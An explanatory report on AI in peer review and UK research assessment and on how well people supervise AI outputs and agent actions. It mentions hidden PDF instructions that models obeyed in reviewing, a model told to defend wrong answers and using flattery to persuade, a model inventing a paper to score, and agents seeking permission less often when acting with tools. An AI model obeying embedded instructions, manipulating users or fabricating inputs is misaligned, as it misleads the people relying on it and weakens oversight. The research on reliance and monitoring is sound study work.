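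The reviewers kept control of their text and scores, and nearly three-quarters of those who received feedback left their reviews unchanged. In the study's examples, those who did revise used the AI in different ways. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table that seemed to answer this, and the reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset. Another had complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. ICML's Policy B forbids reviewers to ask an AI for such questions.

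The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to quote a passage from the paper as proof. Nearly all its advice was about making criticisms more specific. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can help reviewers express their criticisms, but it does not test whether AI can identify which criticisms are right.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that could show more directly what reviewers delegate. For each paper, volunteers review unaided, with a chatbot they can use freely, or with a chatbot and structured guidance. The organisers log every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. Reviewers who know their chats are logged may ask the chatbot for less than they otherwise would.

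### AI scores in UK research assessment

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's national assessment of university research. Expert panels grade papers and other outputs from 4* down to 1* or unclassified, and the results influence how universities share about £2 billion of public money a year. Universities first review their own researchers' work to decide what to submit. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher, 2025) cites an estimate that review groups accounted for 34% of £430 million in preparation costs, or about £146 million. It argues that AI could do much of this internal reviewing. Confidentiality is not an obstacle because the papers are already public.

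The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 822 business and management papers that 11 universities had submitted to the 2021 REF. They told it to be "hypercritical" and to score each paper's rigour, originality and significance out of 100. They ran each paper through the model five times and averaged the scores.

The researchers could not compare these AI scores with the panel's, because the REF had destroyed its scores for individual papers. It had published only the percentage of each university's work at each grade, so the researchers used those percentages to set cut-offs for the AI scores. If a panel had awarded 4* to 30 of a university's 100 papers, they would set the 4* cut-off just below the 30th-highest AI score. Across all the universities, a paper needed an AI score of about 49 for 2*, 59 for 3* and 69 for 4*.

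Within one university, this procedure reproduces the published profile whatever scores the AI gives. Suppose a panel gave 4* to 40 papers, 3* to 45 and 2* to 15. Assigning those same grades to the 100 papers at random would reproduce the profile, but on average only about 39 papers would get the grade the panel gave them (0.40² + 0.45² + 0.15² = 0.385). A university choosing which papers to submit needs to know which ones are good, and it can't learn that from a matching profile.

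A somewhat better test is whether the same cut-offs work for every university, as they should if the AI and the panel applied the same standard. They did not work very well. The cut-off for 4* ranged from about 63 at one university to 77 at another, a wide range given that most of the AI's scores fell between 50 and 70. A paper with a score of 70 would get 4* at the first university and 3* at the second. Fletcher and colleagues attribute much of the spread to two unusual universities, but the study covered only 11, so two are hard to disregard.

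The researchers also checked 18 papers that two universities had both submitted. The AI gave 15 of them the same grade both times. Two of the other three got one grade of 3* or higher and one of 2* or lower, the difference that matters most because only 3* and 4* work earns funding. The researchers conclude that this suggests "a 90% confidence rate" in selecting papers by AI alone. But it suggests only that the AI's grades are usually consistent, not that they are accurate, since a model that gave every paper 4* would have been consistent on all 18.

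The AI also did not allow for the year of publication, so it might mark down an idea that was new in 2015 because it is well known now. In early tests through the ordinary chat window, the paper sometimes failed to reach the model, which then invented a paper and gave it a plausible score.

Fletcher and colleagues recommend that people examine the borderline papers and those whose scores vary most between runs. This would save time, but it assumes that the AI's mistakes are mostly among those papers. If the AI consistently undervalues a certain kind of work, it could give that work low, stable scores, and no person would examine it.

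UKRI has announced a trial on grant applications that could provide better evidence. It will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions UKRI made. Those decisions are an imperfect standard, however. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers, so even an excellent AI would often disagree with one of the committees.

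### What REF 2029 and the universities allow

REF 2029 (2026) published the final guidance and criteria for the next exercise on 11 November 2026. Universities must submit by November 2028, and expert panels will again assess the work. Three weeks after the guidance was published, an official at Research England, one of the four bodies that run the REF, warned that the "social acceptability" of bringing AI tools into the exercise would be a large challenge (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). The panels therefore seem unlikely to use AI for scoring this time.

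Universities have more freedom in their internal REF preparations. University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help with modelling and drafting but leaves every decision on quality and selection to the university's REF groups. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* lets staff use AI to identify eligible outputs and draft case studies. Some other universities already use generative AI to assess research quality, according to Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*, which describes a study led by the University of Bristol.

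Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports on a study that surveyed nearly 400 academics and professional staff. Two-thirds strongly disagreed with using AI to support universities' internal assessment of outputs, and three-quarters with its use by REF panels.

### Whether to delegate the score

The best argument for delegating scores to AI is that reviewers have too much to read. ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 valid ones in 2026. UKRI wants to halve its grant processing time by 2031. AI might do no worse than a tired reviewer who skims the paper.

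Consistency is a weaker argument. Fletcher and colleagues say that AI is at least "consistently imperfect", whereas time pressure and personal connections sway human reviewers unpredictably. But when three reviewers make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out. If one model scored every paper in the country and undervalued interview-based studies, for example, it would undervalue all of them. People could correct a consistent bias, but they would need trustworthy human scores to find it.

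Reviewers also doubt that AI has the necessary expertise. One respondent to IOP Publishing's 2025 survey complained that an AI review might include a question about why the authors chose a model, but not one about whether they had tested it against a particular alternative, which could expose a major weakness. Newer systems may well include that question.

Manipulation may be harder to solve. ICML's hidden phrases worked because language models followed instructions in the PDF, and an author could use the same method to ask for a high score. Organisers can search for hidden text, but they can do much less about authors who run drafts through the scoring model and keep whatever wording raises the score. Fletcher and colleagues cite a warning that authors might start writing for the AI instead of their readers. They reply that people already game the present system. That is true, but authors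 can't test repeated drafts on a REF panel as they could on a model.

More accurate AI scores would not remove every objection. UKRI says it selects assessors for their knowledge and judgement, and a researcher whose career depends on a grade may want it to come from someone who understood the work. About half of the respondents to ICML's second survey said that, as authors, they would require reviewers to work without AI, even though the other option left all the judging to people.

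## Whether keeping the final step keeps control

Requiring a person to approve every AI output doesn't ensure that they think about what they approve. A teacher who clicks "send" on thirty drafted comments has formally made thirty final judgements, but if she would have sent them whatever they contained, the chatbot determined what her pupils read. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence oneself.

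The approvals don't show whether she was paying attention, because a careful reader would also approve thirty good comments. Researchers therefore give people wrong outputs and count how many they accept.

### Following wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rate their confidence in each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In three of the four experiments, there was also a group for whom it was right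 half the time. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student.

The table shows how many students switched to the advisor's answer in that last conversation. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint that gave the answer without reasons.

| Experiment | Last question | Told the right answer after each round | Switched, advisor right so far | Switched, advisor wrong so far |
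|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people), conversation | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | Same | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Same | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint only | Same | No | 19% | 16% |

In the first experiment, the advisor's last answer was right for about half the students. Of those who started with the wrong answer and received correct advice, 76% ended up right. Of those who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, only 18% kept their answer. Accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

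Learning the right answers made a large difference. Students who learned them came to distrust the bad advisor, though many still followed it. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no clear effect on the advisor's influence (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are closer to the students without feedback, because they ask when they don't know the answer.

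These rates are probably higher than in daily use, because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend its mistakes. The students also had little to lose by being wrong.

In experiments by Shaw and Nave, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. One experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them a 30-second limit for each puzzle. Another, with 450, tested payment and immediate feedback. The AI's wrong answers lowered accuracy in every condition, even when people received payment and feedback. Its correct answers offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure and added to the gains from payment. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who enjoy thinking hard rejected the wrong answers more often, and people who trusted technology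 more rejected them less often.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. "I don't know" is often a useful answer for someone with the final say, because it gives them a reason to ask a colleague.

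### First answers, fluent reasons and missing options

Even an answer with no argument can influence people through anchoring, in which they start from the first answer they see and move too little away from it. The one-line hints in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues come close to testing this. Students had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, yet 17% of those who saw a hint switched to the wrong answer. The formula the researchers used for chance switching in their first experiment gives a rate of about 2.5% for people that confident. These students had all committed to an answer before they saw the hint. A teacher who sees the AI's mark before she reads the essay has no answer of her own to defend, so the anchor may well be stronger for her.

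Students found the wrong answer much more persuasive when it came with reasons. In the same experiment, 42% of students switched after a conversation, more than twice as many as after a hint. In a fourth experiment, students trusted AI advisors more often than human ones (83% versus 65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Fluent text may persuade people because nothing in it makes them pause. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people respond much more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. For example, a comment on an essay can be consistent throughout and still praise a paragraph the pupil never wrote. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some considered the chatbot more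 reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

Experiments on what happens when AI has already chosen the options are harder to find. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, argues that anyone who chooses among an AI's options has delegated the choice of what to leave out, and gives the example of a recruiter who picks from an AI-generated shortlist. No experiment is needed to see that this limits the recruiter's choice. If the shortlist includes the best applicant 70% of the time, even a recruiter with perfect judgement will miss her 30% of the time, and nothing on the shortlist will look wrong. An experiment could show whether recruiters notice that somebody may be missing and ask to see the other applicants.

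The trivia tournament described at the start offers a little evidence. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI suggestions, and when neither the team nor the AIs had the right answer at first, the team found it in 5.5% of cases. But the team had already got these hard questions wrong once, so the team might have done no better without the suggestions.

AI wording can also narrow what people say. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

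### The same people before and after seeing the answer

The tournament is most useful for comparing two kinds of decision by the same people. Gor and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer the team had seen.

Teams did reasonably well at the first decision, but their timing was poor. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and those teams captured 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained them. Yet they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted it too late, often after it had lost them points.

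The second decision went better.

| Answers to the bonus questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| The team, before seeing the AI suggestions | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team, after seeing the suggestions | 81.7% |

Here the people who had the final say clearly improved the result. Muting an AI and adopting its answer are not quite comparable decisions, because the researchers judged muting against perfect knowledge of the future and adoption against the right answer. Still, teams could judge an answer they had seen, whereas muting required them to predict how an AI would do on questions nobody had read out yet.

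Despite the low error rates given earlier, 1.7% for over-reliance and 3.9% for under-reliance (1.5% and 3.7% in the published abstract), teams often kept a wrong first answer when one AI agreed with it. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time (60.7% in the published abstract). When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. Teams seem to have favored whichever answer had the most support. When they revised an answer, they followed agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and the AIs' explanations in only 4.4%.

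When explanations did matter, people didn't always respond to the features that predicted a correct answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, some with the help of a language model. How well an explanation reflected an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was were good predictors of whether the answer was right. But people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording.

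These players resisted wrong answers much better than the students did because they knew their subject, could see which AIs had been right in earlier rounds, and often had two suggestions to compare. The measures also differ. The 1.7% is a share of all the questions the team had right at first, including those where the AIs were also right and the team had no wrong answer to resist, while the students always faced an advisor who disagreed. Practice also helped. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end.

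### Approving what an agent does

An agent that edits files or runs commands may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. This repetition might weaken a user's control more than any single persuasive answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests from its programming agent. That rate is weak evidence of how much attention users paid, because nearly all the commands were probably safe.

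Anthropic also ran a much more informative experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time overall. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is the best evidence here that a run of harmless outputs reduces attention. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% at which ordinary users refuse ordinary commands, although the two groups were doing different work.

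Anthropic's alternative, an automated check that is itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 943 commands that the testers or the check stopped, the check missed only six. Adding the testers' review to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the study has gaps that favour the check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have hurt them. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode,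 and a model graded the harm. Even with these gaps, 13.6% is a poor result for the human reviewers, and an outside study would have to find something very different to justify having people approve every step.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all approvals switched off.

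People paid more attention to larger decisions. When the agent presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste, but users who wanted changes had at least read the plan.

### From approving to monitoring

People can stop approving every step and still supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people who had used Claude Code more gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more.

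| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that users change strategy as they gain experience, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible for software, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

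The figures fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, whereas someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder work. These users are also an unusual group. The analysis of approvals covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the results came out in February had averaged about five a day.

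People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Nobody has yet reported how many harmful actions people catch in time by monitoring, so monitoring can't yet be compared with the 13.6%.

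People who monitor an agent give up the final judgement on its individual actions, because they see an action only as it happens or afterwards. This matters much more if the agent has emailed every customer than if it has renamed a file. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million that is still about 8,000 actions.

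When an agent can take reversible actions alone but must ask a person about the rest, the agent itself often has to recognise which are which. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Rewording the same question changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. A user who relies on the agent to bring her the important decisions may never see some of them. But the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so a rule such as "always ask before emailing a customer" is safer than relying on the agent to know what is important.

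### When a human check makes things worse

A reviewer can also do harm by changing outputs that were right. The cost comparison for checking assumed that this never happened. Without that assumption, a review changes the share of correct results by

*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* and *d* are, as before, the chances that the AI is wrong and that the reviewer catches the error, and *f* is the chance that she replaces a right output with a wrong one. Suppose she corrects 30% of errors and spoils 2% of right outputs.

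| The AI is wrong | Errors corrected, per 100 outputs | Right outputs spoiled, per 100 outputs | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 more correct |
| 5% of the time | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 fewer correct |

The same reviewer improves the weaker AI's work but makes the better AI's work slightly worse. When an AI is wrong 5% of the time, her review raises accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct output. As AI improves, a check that raised accuracy two years ago may therefore lower it today, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

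The quiz teams passed this test easily, but not everyone does. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people gave the odds of an answer before and after interacting with a language model. They moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong, so they were exercising some judgement, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people's interventions cost them money in a negotiation game. Players could use AI as an advisor, a coach or a delegate that made proposals for them. They bypassed the AI in 45–57% of turns, and those with an advisor made its proposals more cautious. The delegate did better because nobody made its offers more cautious. The interventions were not necessarily all mistakes, since players may have wanted to seem fair to the people they negotiated with, which the payoffs did not measure.

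Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of error does more harm than the other, as is usually the case. A reviewer who makes slightly more errors in total can still be worth having if she prevents the serious ones.

### Making people think before they approve

The best-known attempt to restore judgement is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people that tested "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions. One design had people make their own decision before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI's answer and an explanation appeared straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people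 who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking are already better at resisting wrong answers, so forced reflection may help least with the people who are more likely to accept them.

Recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's is not enough to keep control. All the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did so, and most still gave up right answers they were unsure of. The quiz teams did it too, and sometimes kept a wrong answer because one AI gave the same one. The main benefit is that a person notices when she and the AI disagree, and so knows what to check. When she is marking an essay, however, this takes up the time she hoped to save.

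A delay takes less effort, but it only gives people the chance to think. A teacher could spend the thirty seconds looking at her phone instead of forming a view of the essay.

Newer designs give people questions or arguments to consider before they approve the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this in AI-assisted writing. Participants rated whether an AI-generated plan or draft was ready to use, went through an exercise about its assumptions or a "what if" question, and could then revise their rating. It makes sense to do this when reviewing a plan, because a wrong assumption is easier to remove before the AI has written ten pages based on it. *Confirmation bias* showed some people AI-written arguments for both possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, these people were more accurate than those who saw no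 arguments. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that approvers benefit from seeing arguments for the other answer.

Another idea is to mark the passages an AI is least sure of. Blanchard and colleagues list experiments that highlighted doubtful product information or added phrases of uncertainty to medical answers. Such marks can direct attention well only if the AI's confidence is lower where it is wrong. In the tournament it often wasn't, and teams that relied on the AIs' confidence scores when revising an answer were right 52.3% of the time. An AI with 93% confidence in its arithmetic told one team that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, when it is nitrogen. A highlighting system based on such scores would have left that mistake unmarked, and people might have read the unmarked text less carefully. Explanations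 that cited specific clues in the question worked better, helping people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

When nobody can read everything closely, a person can check a random sample instead. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon. A tired person who approves all of them one by one might catch 5% of the bad ones, like the testers late in their sessions. If she picked 20 at random and examined them closely enough to catch 90% of the bad ones among them, she would catch 9% overall. Most mistakes would still get through, as with exam scripts, so sampling suits work that people can undo. No experiment seems to have compared sampling with approving everything.

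An organisation could also plant a few known errors among the outputs sent for approval, as Anthropic did with its testers. Of these methods, only this one measures whether reviewers catch errors before approving an output. If they approve most of the planted errors, the organisation learns that the review offers little protection, without waiting for a real mistake to reveal it.

A person still has to review irreversible actions before they happen. Anthropic makes automatic checks the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do that well if they haven't just approved dozens of minor requests, such as renaming a file.
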